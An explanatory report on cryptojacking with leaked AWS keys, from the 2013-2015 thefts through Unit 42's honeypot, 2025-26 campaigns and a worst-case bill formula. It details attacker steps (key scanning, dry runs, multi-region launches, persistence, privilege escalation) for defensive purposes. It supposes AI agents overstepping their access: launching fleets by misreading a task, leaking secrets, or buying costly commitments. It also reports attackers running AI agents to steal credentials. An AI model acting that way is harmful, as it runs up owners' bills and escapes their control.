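# Cryptojacking through leaked cloud keys, and what it teaches about keys held by AI agents

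## Cloud keys, mining and the first thefts

Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers without permission. In the cloud version, a thief finds a key to someone's account with a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power by the second or hour), starts as many servers as the account allows, and mines on them until the owner or the provider notices. The provider then bills the owner for the servers. Reports of such thefts go back at least to December 2013, and the best-known early ones involve Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

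### How a key rents a server

A program can order a server from a cloud provider over the internet, and the provider's software carries out an ordinary order without anyone having to approve it. The customer gets an instance, which is a virtual server that uses a share of a physical computer but behaves like a whole one. On AWS, the order is a single command, RunInstances. The program specifies the number of instances in the command, according to AWS, so ordering a hundred takes no more work than ordering one.

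The provider uses the access key to determine whose account to bill. As AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* explains, the key has two parts, an identifier and a secret string of characters, which a program uses together to sign its requests. If the signature is valid, AWS treats the request as coming from the key's owner. According to AWS's *Secure access keys*, anyone who has the key has the same access as the owner. The owner can limit this by adding conditions, for instance that the key works only from certain networks.

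The access a key gives depends on its permissions. An AWS account can contain many users, and the account's administrator attaches policies to each user that list what that user may do. A key inherits its user's permissions. Kruse, in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, says a stranger with a copied key could, for example, launch an instance or store a file, if the policies permit it. A key whose user may only store files can't start a server, but the root key, which belongs to the account as a whole, can do everything.

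Regions and quotas set the remaining limits. A region is one of the provider's geographic sites, such as Northern California or Ireland. A quota caps how much of a resource an account can run at once, and a launch that would exceed it fails. AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* describes default quotas for each region (EC2 is the service that rents out instances). AWS now counts in vCPUs, or virtual processors. In one AWS example, a quota of 256 vCPUs allows 32 servers with 8 each, or 16 servers with 16 each. An older help page from RightScale, a company that sold software for managing clouds, gives a simpler default of 20 instances per region. Because every region has its own quota, a thief who uses all of them gets a much larger fleet. Quotas also don't cap spending, so an account that runs at its quota for three days costs three times as much as one that does so for a day.

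This kind of access key is a long-term key, which works until somebody disables or deletes it. A temporary credential also has an identifier and a secret, but it comes with a token that indicates when it expires. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* gives lifetimes from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS no longer recognizes the credential. Because a long-term key has no such limit, one left in the public code of a forgotten project can be a danger for years.

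### Why thieves mine

Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies use proof-of-work mining to keep a record of payments without a bank. Computers compete to find a number that, when combined with the latest batch of payments and run through a fixed formula, gives a result below a set target. No shortcut is known, so they guess billions of times, and the winner receives new coins.

By 2013 Bitcoin miners had moved to chips built only for Bitcoin's formula, and a rented general-purpose server could no longer compete. Litecoin uses a different formula, scrypt, whose designers meant it to suit ordinary processors and resist specialized hardware. Monero, which appeared in 2014 and later became the usual choice of cloud thieves, was designed with the same aim and also hides who paid whom.

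Mining suits a thief because it turns computing time directly into money, with no need to find a buyer for stolen data or negotiate a ransom. The thief only needs an account that the provider will keep renting servers to, even if it contains nothing of value, which is why the early victims include a blogger and an analyst with a test account.

### The thefts of 2013 to 2015

Amazon told Luke Chadwick, a programmer in Melbourne, that it had found his key in one of his GitHub repositories (project folders that hold code and its history). He logged in and found a bill for $3,420. Someone had started 20 large instances with 32 virtual processors each, and had used 1,427 instance-hours, according to CoinDesk's *Online Thief Steals Amazon Account to Mine Litecoins in the Cloud*. That is just under three days per machine, at about $2.40 an hour. Before shutting the instances down on December 16,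 2013, Chadwick attached the disk from one of them to his own server and found that the instance had been mining litecoins. He pointed out that this was worse than earlier leaks of login keys on GitHub because those keys could only open existing machines, whereas his could create new ones.

Chadwick's thief probably ran 20 instances because that was the default limit for a region. awslimitchecker's *Supported Limits*, the documentation of a tool that compares accounts with their quotas, lists the same limit for the type of instance the thief used, though the list dates from some years later. In the online discussion of Chadwick's post, *My run-in with unauthorised Litecoin mining on AWS*, by vertis (2013), two other people described the same thing happening to them, each with 20 instances.

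The thief made little money. Commenters in the same discussion estimated that the whole fleet earned about $18 a day, or a little over $50 in three days. CoinDesk assumed a mining speed nearly nine times as high, based on figures from people mining a different coin, but even at that speed the total would have been less than $500. Some commenters concluded that the thief was a fool, because servers with graphics processors would have mined faster. Another replied that criminals don't care what their victims lose, and compared the theft to wrecking a car's window and dashboard for a stereo that sells for $50. A later case supports that reply. In Tom's Hardware's *$45,000 AWS Crypto-Mining Hack Generates $800 of Monero*, the thief made less than two cents for every dollar on the bill, about the same ratio as in the commenters' estimate for Chadwick. An owner therefore can't judge their likely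 loss by what a thief is likely to earn.

Rich Mogull's case followed within weeks. Mogull, a security analyst, described what happened in unusual detail, including his own errors, on the blog of Securosis, the research firm he headed. He was building a small program to demonstrate cloud security at a conference. The program needed an AWS key, and he took the usual precaution of keeping it in a separate configuration file that never left his computer. He put the rest of the code on GitHub. But that included test.rb, a file he had used to try out bits of code, which still contained the key in a commented-out line. The computer skips such a line when it runs the program, but anyone who opens the file can read it. Mogull checked the code before publishing it. He saw the part that fetched the key from the configuration file but missed the commented-out line.

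Strangers found the key within about 36 hours. When AWS emailed Mogull in January 2014, ten large instances had been running for 72 hours and the charges had reached about $500. Five of the instances were in Northern California and five in Ireland, so nothing looked wrong in the two regions where he did most of his work. He had switched on CloudTrail, AWS's log of the commands an account receives, but it did not yet cover Northern California or Ireland, so he had no record of where the commands came from. On a copy of one server's disk he found a mining program for ordinary processors, another for graphics processors, and Tor, which disguises the origin of network traffic. Another quota may explain why there were five instances in each region, because awslimitchecker gives 5 per region as the default for one type of graphics server. This is a guess, since Mogull doesn't name the type.

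He blamed himself for having no billing alerts, for cleaning up the code badly, and for using a key with hardly any restrictions. The missing restrictions allowed someone who found the key in one file to start a fleet of servers. He had put off adding them until the end because the program was half finished, he couldn't predict which permissions it would need, and writing AWS policies is tedious. Anyone who sets up a key for an AI agent will be tempted to put off restricting it for the same reasons.

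People who replied to Mogull's post reported larger bills than his, of about $2,400, $3,088 and $15,000. Another reported $50,000 in four days on an account that had only ever run one very small server. These figures are self-reported, but they are consistent with what happened to Ryan Hellyer.

Hellyer, a WordPress developer, published his website's code one evening in 2014. He knew that the site's configuration file had to stay private, so he moved it and set Git, the software that uploads the code, to ignore it. But he also uploaded a forgotten copy ending in ".save", which he thought a text editor might have created automatically. WP Tavern's *Ryan Hellyer's AWS Nightmare* reports that about 12 hours later he counted around 600 servers, with more than 80 in each of seven locations. It is unclear how the thieves got past the usual limit of 20. His billing page still showed $17 because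 AWS's billing figures lagged behind the servers' actual use. By the time he had finished cleaning up, the bill had climbed to $3,087.97 and then to $5,994.08. Removing the servers took two hours because the thieves had turned on protection against accidental deletion, which he had to switch off one server at a time.

Hellyer did not use EC2. His key was there so that a plugin could back up files to S3, Amazon's storage service. The keys leaked by Andrew Hoffman, founder of DevFactor, were also for S3, by his account. Nextgov's *Bitcoin Farmers Grab Amazon Cloud Computing Power* (2015) covered his case that January. Hoffman said that Figaro, a tool he was using, had posted his "Amazon S3 keys" to GitHub. (Programmers use Figaro to keep keys out of shared code; a commenter on Chadwick's post had recommended it for that purpose a year earlier.) He noticed and removed the keys within five minutes.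 The next morning he had four emails and a missed call from Amazon about 140 servers, and a bill of $2,375. A thief who filled the default quota of 20 servers in each of seven regions would have reached 140, but Nextgov does not say where the servers ran.

Hoffman described the key that started 140 servers as a storage key, but it must have carried wider permissions than he thought. A key can do only what its user is permitted to do, so AWS would have refused the order if those permissions had covered only storage. The key may well have been a root key. Many people made the same mistake. Arq's *Time to remove or rotate your AWS access keys*, a post by a maker of backup software, told customers that they had probably created a root key just to back up their files. When a reader explained to Hellyer that a key could be restricted to S3, he answered that he'd had no idea. By then AWS was urging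 customers, in Barr's *Important Change*, to create users with limited permissions and stop relying on root keys.

Another theft occurred in 2015, after a South African developer named Carlo put his code in what he believed was a private repository. A bug in the GitHub extension for Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool, made the repository public. The theft left him with a $6,500 AWS bill, according to AWSInsider's *Developer Hit with $6,500 AWS Bill from Visual Studio Bug* (2015). AWS forgave the charges in all five cases.

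It is hard to tell how many other keys were exposed. A 2014 search of GitHub for AWS keys returned almost 10,000 results, according to iTnews' *AWS urges developers to scrub GitHub of secret keys*. Some of those must have been examples or keys that no longer worked, but a security tester who tried one at random was able to upload and delete a file. Keys were still leaking in May 2026, when Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had left administrative AWS keys in a public GitHub repository. A researcher suspected that the contractor was using GitHub to keep a work laptop and a home computer in sync, which was also one of Hellyer's reasons for putting his site there. Thieves are also still using stolen keys. TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* describes automated campaigns that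 had miners running within minutes.

Carlo's and Hoffman's keys leaked because software did something its user had not intended, and Hellyer's may have leaked the same way. Giving a key to an AI agent increases that risk, since an agent is a program in which an AI model chooses the next step and carries it out, often by writing files, running commands or publishing code. An agent-held key is any credential that such a program can use, whether it can read the secret string or can only send requests through software that keeps the string hidden. The provider accepts any request with a valid signature and sufficient permissions, whether it comes from an agent or a thief. An agent with a key like Hoffman's could start 140 servers simply by misunderstanding its task. If it can also read the secret, it can copy it into a test file, as Mogull did, and strangers can then use the key to start servers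 themselves.

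## How a leaked key becomes a fleet of miners

When Mogull investigated the theft from his account in 2014, AWS had no log of the commands for the two regions where the thief's servers ran. Investigators now have far better records, both from victims' logs and from researchers who leaked keys on purpose and watched. In these records, thieves take much the same steps each time, mostly by script, and they can have miners running before the owner opens a warning email.

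### Unit 42's planted keys

The most detailed record is *CloudKeys in the Air* (2023), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 set up a honeypot, a key or system deliberately exposed to observe attackers, and used it to follow a cryptojacking campaign it named EleKtra-Leak. Unit 42 thinks the campaign had been running since at least December 2020.

The thief was wary of traps. Anyone who holds an AWS key can find out which account it belongs to, and this thief seems to have kept a list of accounts that leaked keys suspiciously often. Unit 42's earlier account ended up on the list, so the researchers wrote software that created a new AWS account for each attempt, filled it with partly random contents and destroyed it afterwards. The software also copied a randomly chosen public GitHub repository, wrote a key into a random file in the copy and immediately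 deleted the key. The deletion made the leak look less like bait, and anyone who searched the project's history could still find the key because Git keeps earlier versions of every file.

AWS reacted so fast that it interfered with the experiment. GitHub's secret scanning, an automatic search for strings that look like credentials, found the keys and alerted AWS. Within two minutes of the leak, AWS had attached its quarantine policy, which stops the key's user from starting servers, among other things. At first the researchers left the policy in place, and the thief looked around but could do little with the account. Later the researchers built a tool that replaced the policy with the original, overly generous permissions so they could see the rest of the theft.

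Unit 42 says the quarantine would have prevented the attack, so the stages after the initial reconnaissance happened only because Unit 42 had removed it. Those stages show what a thief does with a leaked key that AWS has not noticed, such as one leaked somewhere other than GitHub.

In one logged attempt, AWS attached the quarantine policy at 13:30:22, and the thief's first request arrived at 13:34:15, just under four minutes later. Unit 42 puts the interval from exposure to first use at less than five minutes. The thief's software then sent more than 400 requests in seven minutes, repeating the same steps in region after region. AWS acted in time because its response was automatic. An owner who had to read an email, log in and find the right key would probably have been too late.

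### Finding the key

GitHub lets anyone list its public repositories, so a program can follow new ones as they appear. Unit 42 believes the EleKtra-Leak thief continually copied public repositories and searched the copies, including old versions of files, for AWS keys.

Unit 42 first leaked its keys in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data in a limited set of characters, which anyone can reverse. No thief found them, although free search tools such as TruffleHog can recognise AWS keys in that form. Unit 42 suspects that thieves avoid these tools because the tools raise too many false alarms. Once the researchers switched to plain text, the thief found the keys. Encoding still gives an owner little protection, since a thief can add a decoding step at any time.

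How soon someone tries a leaked key also depends on where it leaks. *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (Pack, 2024) describes an experiment with two canary tokens, decoys that look like ordinary AWS keys and alert their owner when someone uses them. Pack, then an intern at the Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, put one in the source code of an online shop he helped to maintain and the other in a GitHub repository whose name any researcher would recognise as a test.

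| Where the key was | Time to first use | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, plain text in an old version of a file (Unit 42) | Under five minutes | The EleKtra-Leak thief |
| GitHub, in Base64 (Unit 42) | No thief found it | Nobody |
| GitHub, in an obvious test repository (Pack) | Minutes | Almost entirely one company |
| Source code of an online shop (Pack) | Three days | One visitor using a VPN |

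Both GitHub results put the delay at minutes, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Pack received so many alerts about his GitHub key that he turned them off, but nearly all of the attempts came from a single company, and he acknowledges that security firms and researchers, as well as criminals, test leaked keys. His result therefore shows how quickly strangers notice a key on GitHub, but not how quickly a miner would have started.

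The three days for the online shop are even less certain. Pack had one key on one website, and he warns that his data can't support a general rule. He also points out that a program may have collected the key long before testing it. An owner who finds a key in a web page should assume someone already has it.

Thieves have not necessarily become much faster since Mogull's key lasted up to 36 hours. Hoffman removed his keys within five minutes, so either someone had already copied them or a thief later found them in the project's history. Both methods still worked in 2023.

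Thieves also get keys from places that a scanner of public GitHub code doesn't cover. In November 2025, a thief took keys from public S3 buckets (storage folders), according to *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), an investigation for the security company Sysdig. The thief had been searching for buckets named according to the conventions of common AI tools, and these buckets held documents for an AI system to consult. Other thieves steal keys directly from programmers' machines. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal group, TeamPCP, that tampered with widely used software packages so that they installed programs for stealing cloud and developer credentials. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 83% of the compromises it studied from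 the second half of 2025 to compromised identities, a category that includes stolen tokens and staff whom criminals had tricked over the phone.

The owner can see almost no sign of this first stage. The thief has not yet contacted the cloud provider, so the account's log has no record of the theft. GitHub's audit records can show that somebody copied a repository, and Unit 42 recommends watching them, but copies of a public project are usually innocent. If GitHub's scanner has caught the leak, the earliest trace in the AWS log may be AWS attaching the quarantine policy.

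### Testing the key and sizing up the account

The thief has to use the key to learn whether it works, and from then on there are traces. AWS's CloudTrail log records the request, the time, the network address it came from and a short label identifying the software that sent it. In Pack's online shop case, the alert showed a VPN address and a Python script that used AWS's own programming library. (A VPN passes traffic through another computer and so hides where it started.)

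AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a much larger campaign that used the same library and began on November 2, 2025. GuardDuty is a service that watches a customer's account for signs of attack if the customer has turned it on. The library alone is a poor warning sign because many legitimate programs use it. GuardDuty raised its first alerts because the requests came from a network and a location that were unusual for the keys' owners, and because they were of kinds those owners didn't normally make.

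A thief can make the source address less useful to defenders. The thief Unit 42 described used a VPN, and the one Sysdig described used a tool that changed the address with every request. Changing the address this often defeats any defence that groups requests by source address, though each new address may still look out of place.

Next the thief finds out what the key can do. In the EleKtra-Leak log, the first request was for a list of regions, followed by requests for the account's general settings and the types of server available in each region. These requests only read information, and an administrator might make any of them on an ordinary day. Only their quantity stands out, and Brucato and Clark advise defenders to look for a single user listing resources on a large scale across many regions.

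The thieves in the AWS campaign were more methodical. They first looked up the account's EC2 quotas to learn how many servers they could start, then tested their permissions with dry runs. A dry run is a request to start a server, marked so that AWS checks whether it would be allowed but doesn't carry it out. It shows the thief whether the key can be used for mining, and no server appears on the owner's bill or list of machines.

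Dry runs do appear in CloudTrail, however, and AWS suggests that organisations that don't normally use them set an alarm for them. This is probably the best early warning, since the request is unusual and nothing has started yet, but it leaves little time to respond. AWS reports that the thief looked up quotas, made the dry runs and had miners running within ten minutes of first access. An alarm that messages a person may be too slow, but one that disables the key automatically could be fast enough.

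### Launching across regions

The EleKtra-Leak thief's software first created security groups, which are sets of rules about what network traffic a server accepts. It then started several servers in every region it could reach, favouring a large type with 96 virtual processors (vCPUs). A quota of 256 vCPUs per region, like the one in AWS's example, would allow only two such servers in each, so the thief had good reason to use every region.

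The thief could set up the mining without logging in to the servers, because AWS lets a customer attach a script to an order for a server, and the server runs the script as it starts. The thief's script fetched an encrypted mining program from Google Drive, decrypted it and ran it. The servers started from private disk images the thief had prepared, some based on an old version of Ubuntu, a common operating system.

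CloudTrail records the request to launch each server, including its type, region and disk image identifier, but not the start-up script. Unit 42 recovered the script by examining the servers' disks, much as Chadwick and Mogull had done ten years earlier. Deleting every server stops the charges but also destroys the proof of what the servers were doing, so it is worth copying one disk first.

The November 2025 campaign used several of AWS's services for renting computing power. It started with containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. Amazon's container service, ECS, groups them into clusters and can run them without the customer setting up a server. The thieves created dozens of clusters, sometimes more than 50 in a single attack. In the one request that AWS reproduces, they asked for ten copies of a container, each with 16 virtual processors. The container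 held a mining program that used every processor available to it.

They also created 14 auto scaling groups. AWS adds or removes servers to keep each group at the size the customer sets. The thieves set each group to aim for 20 servers and allowed it to grow to 999, for a combined target of 280 and a maximum of 13,986. AWS doesn't say how many servers ran, and the account's quotas would normally have stopped the groups far short of the maximum.

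The thieves had planned around the quotas. They set up some groups to request servers at the regular price and others to request spot instances, which AWS rents out cheaply from spare capacity and counts under a separate quota. Many of the spot groups requested expensive machines with graphics processors. When the groups could not grow any further, the thieves ordered single servers to use up whatever was left. To work out what a stolen key could start, an owner has to add up all of these quotas, including the one for containers.

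By this point, CloudTrail shows the new clusters, groups and servers. GuardDuty can also detect mining from network traffic, because a miner has to contact a known mining service to receive work. An optional part of GuardDuty monitors the programs running on the machines. AWS's report, which comes from the team that builds GuardDuty, presents the case as a success for the product, with alerts at every stage. The report doesn't include how long the miners ran in a typical account or how many customers acted on the alerts in time, so it is better evidence that the attack can be detected than that the alerts limit customers' bills.

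AWS also doesn't say how the thieves got the keys, which may have come from public code, infected laptops or somewhere else. It says only that the keys were valid and had near-administrator permissions, and that the thieves didn't exploit any flaw in AWS. The container image was downloaded more than 100,000 times before its removal from Docker Hub, a public library of such images. We can't infer the number of victims from this, because one account running hundreds of containers can download the same image hundreds of times.

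### Counting the miners

Unit 42 tried to measure the size of EleKtra-Leak by watching where the mined coins went. The script on each server contained the address of the thief's Monero wallet. The servers worked through a mining pool, a service in which many miners work together and share the rewards, and this pool published statistics for each wallet. Between August 30 and October 6, 2023, Unit 42 saw 474 different miners mining into the thief's wallet.

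Unit 42 treats these as 474 rented AWS servers, which assumes, as it acknowledges, that the thief used this wallet only for mining on AWS. The miners appeared over more than five weeks, so they were not necessarily all running at once. The number of servers is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since Hellyer counted around 600 in his account alone, more than Unit 42 saw in the whole period.

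Unit 42 also didn't establish how the thief obtained the victims' keys. It didn't trace any of the 474 miners back to a leaked key, and its own experiment is evidence against leaks on GitHub as the source. AWS quarantined the planted keys within two minutes, and the thief could mine with them only because the researchers intervened. Unit 42 suggests that the other victims' keys leaked in a different way or on a different platform, where AWS failed to spot them. It also links the thief to attacks that Intezer, another security company, described in 2021. In those attacks, someone using the same customised mining software broke in through badly secured Docker services, which run containers, and didn't need a leaked AWS key.

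The thief's income is unknown too, because Unit 42 could not trace payments in Monero.

### Making the servers hard to remove

A thief earns more for every hour the miners run, and several steps in the 2025 campaign served only to delay the clean-up. The thieves turned on termination protection for every EC2 server they launched. This is the safeguard against accidental deletion that had slowed Hellyer down. A clean-up script that simply told AWS to delete everything would fail on each of those servers.

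AWS calls this a novel technique, although Hellyer's thieves used it in 2014. If the owner deletes a server in an auto scaling group, the group starts a replacement, so the owner has to deal with the groups before the servers. CloudTrail records each change to termination protection, and a burst of such changes across new servers is hard to explain as legitimate use.

The thieves also set up ways to stay in the account that disabling the leaked key would not have removed. They created a small program on Lambda, an AWS service that runs code on request, and let anyone on the internet call it without a credential. They then created a new user with full access to Amazon's email service and gave it a password and an access key. AWS thinks they intended to send phishing emails.

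The thief in the Sysdig case went further, making new keys for four existing users and creating a fifth user with administrator rights. They also prepared a server with a programming tool open to the internet, which could have let them keep using the machine after losing every AWS credential. In most accounts, new users, new keys and publicly callable programs appear much less often than new servers, so they are good triggers for alarms. The owner can also look for them after the miners are gone.

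### Attackers' use of AI

Neither Unit 42 nor AWS reports any use of AI in these mining campaigns. Ordinary scripts were enough, because the keys already had broad permissions and the steps are nearly identical in every account. AI is more useful to a thief whose key has too few permissions for the usual script, as in the Sysdig case.

On November 28, 2025, Sysdig's researchers watched a thief break into an AWS account with the keys from the public buckets. The keys belonged to a user that could read most of the account, change programs on Lambda and make limited use of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The owner had probably created the user to automate AI tasks. According to Brucato and Clark, it had no direct permission to start servers.

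The thief first tried to take on roles with names like "sysadmin", and failed. They then noticed that an existing Lambda program ran with administrator rights, and replaced its code so that it would create a new key for an administrator and hand it over. The first user they picked was not an administrator despite the name, so they adjusted the code until it worked. The successful run came eight minutes after the theft of the first key. A restriction on that key did not help much, because the key could alter a program that had no such restriction.

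The thief then used 19 identities, five of them users and 14 of them temporary sessions under six roles, so disabling one would have left the others working. The thief next turned to inference theft, which means running AI models on stolen credentials at the owner's expense. After checking that the account was not logging model use, they ran nine models. They then tried to rent servers with graphics processors. Five orders for one of AWS's most powerful types failed because AWS had none available, but a sixth, for a slightly older type at $32.77 an hour, succeeded. The thief shut that server down after five minutes, and nobody knows why. Its set-up script was for training an AI model, so this was not cryptojacking. Brucato and Clark can't tell whether the thief meant to train a model or resell the computing time.

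Their evidence that the thief used AI is circumstantial. They cite the speed of the work and the code's thorough comments and error handling, but EleKtra-Leak's scripts were just as fast in 2023, and careful programmers also write comments. The thief tried account numbers that didn't belong to the victim, including 123456789012, which looks like an AI model's invention but also appears in AWS's own examples. The most convincing sign is that one script tried to download training code from a GitHub repository that has never existed, under the name of the AI company Anthropic. AI models are known to invent plausible addresses, and a person copying from a working example would hardly have written this one. The thief also named one session "claude-session", after Anthropic's model.

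Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes a case in which the use of AI is not in doubt. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up a team of AI agents there, using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks. The agents scanned other organisations' systems and collected credentials, fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that the planning, building and harvesting took less than six hours and yielded thousands of credentials.

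Google's case concerns the first stage of the theft, the supply of keys, and accounts of it don't cover what the attacker did with them. But the later stages were already automated, and a thief with thousands of working credentials can run the same mining script with each one. The September report also describes a theft of computing power in April 2026, when an attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to start servers with graphics processors at the victim's expense. An inventory of cloud keys would not have listed that token, because it was a GitHub credential.

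People still did part of the work in the six-hour harvest, and Google said in September that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. On November 16, it reported one. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares widely used software before and after a security fix, works out what the fix reveals about the flaw, writes an attack and carries it out, with no person involved at any stage. Its targets included French media and education websites, and the thieves were interested in breaking into servers, not in mining. A cloud key stored on an unpatched server may therefore be exposed soon after the fix comes out, even if nobody ever publishes the key. Google found that the tools leave a lot of evidence because they favor speed over stealth.

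## Estimating the largest bill a stolen key can run up

Before issuing a key, an owner can estimate roughly the most a thief could spend with it. The account's quotas and the provider's prices are easy to look up, so the owner only has to guess how long the theft would go unnoticed. Most thefts would cost less than this estimate, but it is still the figure to plan with, because thieves try to use everything an account allows and the owner can't count on a refund.

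### The formula

For servers, the largest bill is the sum, over every region and every type of resource, of:

> quota × hourly price per unit × hours until stopped

Different families of servers have separate quotas, so ordinary servers and graphics servers in Ireland are separate lines of the sum. Containers and spot instances need their own lines too. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* gives the spot limits, also in vCPUs. Spot prices change often, so using the regular price for the spot lines is safest.

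Chadwick's bill fits the formula, since 20 servers at $2.40 an hour for just over 71 hours comes to about $3,420. Running the same fleet in each of seven regions, the number Hellyer's thieves used, would have cost about $24,000.

The formula should use the price of the most expensive server the quota permits, regardless of what the owner normally rents. AWS explains that a customer can swap servers within a family, such as replacing two graphics servers of 96 vCPUs each with one p6-b200.48xlarge, which has 192. The page *p5.48xlarge* from Cloudchipr, a company that tracks cloud prices, lists the p6-b200.48xlarge at $113.93 an hour.

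A thief may be able to use the key to get wider permissions, as the thief in the Sysdig case did, so the list of resources should cover the whole account unless the owner is sure this can't happen. The owner should also check that a thief can't use the key to request higher quotas, because the bill would then have no fixed limit.

Disabling a stolen key does not stop the servers started with it, so the billed hours continue until those servers are stopped, which can be much later. Hellyer needed two hours to remove his. Switching off the whole region makes things worse. AWS's *Enable or disable Amazon Web Services Regions in your account* warns that the owner loses access to everything in the region but is still billed for it.

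Server quotas don't limit every service. Providers charge for AI models by the token (a fragment of text), for email by the message and for storage by the gigabyte. The owner can estimate the largest bill for each service by multiplying the provider's rate limit by the price and by how long a thief could use the key. If a service has no rate limit, the estimate has no upper bound, and the simplest solution is to give the key no access to that service.

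### A worked example

Holori's *AWS c5a.24xlarge Price*, a cloud price listing, gives $3.696 an hour for a server with 96 vCPUs in Northern Virginia in July 2026, or $0.0385 per vCPU-hour. Every ordinary AWS account has 17 regions that the owner can't switch off. A sensible pessimistic guess for how long an attacker's servers would run is 72 hours. That covers a long weekend, and it is how long the servers had been running when AWS emailed Mogull.

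Multiplying 17 regions by 72 hours by $0.0385 gives $47.12 for every vCPU of regional quota. The owner can multiply that by the quota to estimate the largest bill.

| Quota in each region | 17 regions, 72 hours | One region, 72 hours | 17 regions, ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 vCPUs | $236 | $14 | $0.55 |
| 96 vCPUs | $4,524 | $266 | $10 |
| 1,000 vCPUs | $47,124 | $2,772 | $109 |
| 192 vCPUs of graphics servers | $67,369 | $3,963 | $156 |

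The last row is based on running one server with eight H100s (Nvidia graphics processors for AI work) in each region. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* lists this server at $55.04 an hour, more than seven times the ordinary server's price per vCPU. If the p6-b200 machine replaced it, the same quota would allow a bill of about $139,000 in 72 hours.

These graphics figures are the least realistic in the table, because AWS doesn't always have the machines available, as the Sysdig thief found, and many accounts have no quota for them. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives a default quota of zero for the G and VT families, which include graphics servers. Someone who has obtained a large graphics quota for an AI project should still calculate this cost first.

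The other rows may be somewhat low. Holori's *AWS c8a.24xlarge Price* lists a newer server of the same size at $5.173 an hour, 40% more. Holori's *AWS c6a.24xlarge Price* also shows that a similar server costs 26% more in Tokyo than the lowest price listed. An owner who doesn't want to look up every price could double the result to cover both differences together.

AWS has another 17 regions that are off until someone enables them. If the stolen key has permission to enable them, the thief can double the number of regions available. Enabling a region usually takes a few minutes but sometimes takes several hours, and AWS handles six requests at a time per account. These limits would slow down a thief who has only ten minutes, but a weekend would be long enough to enable all 17.

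One further cost doesn't depend on the hours. AWS charges less to customers who commit to paying for one or three years, and at Holori's price a three-year commitment to the 96-vCPU server comes to about $46,900. A miner gains nothing from such a commitment, but an AI agent told to reduce the cloud bill might well buy one. An agent's key therefore shouldn't allow such purchases unless someone has decided that it should.

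### Which factor to cut first

The number of regions is the easiest to change. At no charge, an administrator can add a condition of a few lines to a user's policy so that AWS accepts requests only for chosen regions. For an agent that works in a single region, this cuts the largest server bill by a factor of 17. The main complication is that some AWS services are global and run through one particular region, so the policy may need exceptions for them.

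The condition restricts only the users and programs it is attached to. If the thief can use the key to take over one without the condition, all 17 regions are available again. An owner with a single account for everything therefore gets less protection from the condition than one who applies the restriction to the whole account.

AWS has started to make the restriction a default for some new customers. A sign-up process that it was offering to a limited number of people in August 2026 assigns each project to one region, in Ohio, Stockholm or Sydney, depending on the customer's address. The third column of the table initially applies to such an account, but the customer can turn on advanced features to use other regions.

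Cutting the time does more, but it takes more work. Going from 72 hours to ten minutes divides the bill by 432, which leaves $109 with a quota of 1,000 vCPUs. The owner needs an alarm that works at any hour and a script that stops servers as well as disabling the key. If that script fails without anyone noticing, the estimate goes back up to $47,124. The region condition avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on detection.

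Lowering the quota from 1,000 vCPUs to 96 cuts the largest possible bill by about 90%, but the owner has to know how much capacity the legitimate work needs. The owner has little control over the price per unit, but can set the quota for GPU servers to zero, which removes the most expensive item from the bill.

### What the thief earns

The best-known estimate of the gap between the thief's gain and the victim's loss comes from Sysdig's *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022), which examined TeamTNT, a group (or possibly one man) that had broken into badly secured cloud systems since 2019. Sysdig's researchers found ten Monero wallets in samples of the group's mining software. The wallets had received about 40 coins, worth a little over $8,100 in April 2022. In the researchers' tests, mining one coin on AWS servers cost a median of about $11,000. From this they estimated the victims'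 costs at $430,000, or $53 for every dollar the thief made.

The arithmetic holds up. At $8,100 for 40 coins, one coin was worth about $200, and $11,000 divided by $200 is 55, which is close to 53 given the rounding. However many coins are mined, the ratio is the cost of mining one on rented servers divided by its price. If Monero had been worth twice as much that April, with mining no harder, the ratio would have been about 27.

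The $430,000 figure is less certain. Sysdig calculated what the coins would have cost to mine on AWS at the regular price, rather than adding up actual bills. That could overstate the victims' losses, because TeamTNT mostly broke into machines that were already running, and an owner who pays a fixed monthly price for a server isn't charged more when a miner uses it. On the other hand, the group probably had wallets that Sysdig didn't find, so the total could also be too low. The ratio of mining cost to coin value applies better to the theft of a cloud key than to TeamTNT's attacks, because a thief with a key starts new servers and the owner pays for every hour they run.

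Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) and BetaNews' *Cryptojacking* give the same ratio, but both rely on the same analysis. Actual bills provide better support. The $45,000 theft cost the victim $56 for every dollar mined. Commenters estimated a little over $60 in Chadwick's case, which involved a different coin and happened nine years earlier.

The ratio is always high because renting a cloud server to mine loses money. Anyone with suitable hardware and cheap electricity can mine, and people keep joining until mining barely pays for them. The price of a cloud server has to cover the hardware, the building, the staff and the provider's profit as well as electricity. The attacker spends nothing, although BetaNews describes the ratio as an attacker spending £53 for every £1 received. If a server costs its owner $100 and mines $2 worth of coins, the attacker makes $2 of profit.

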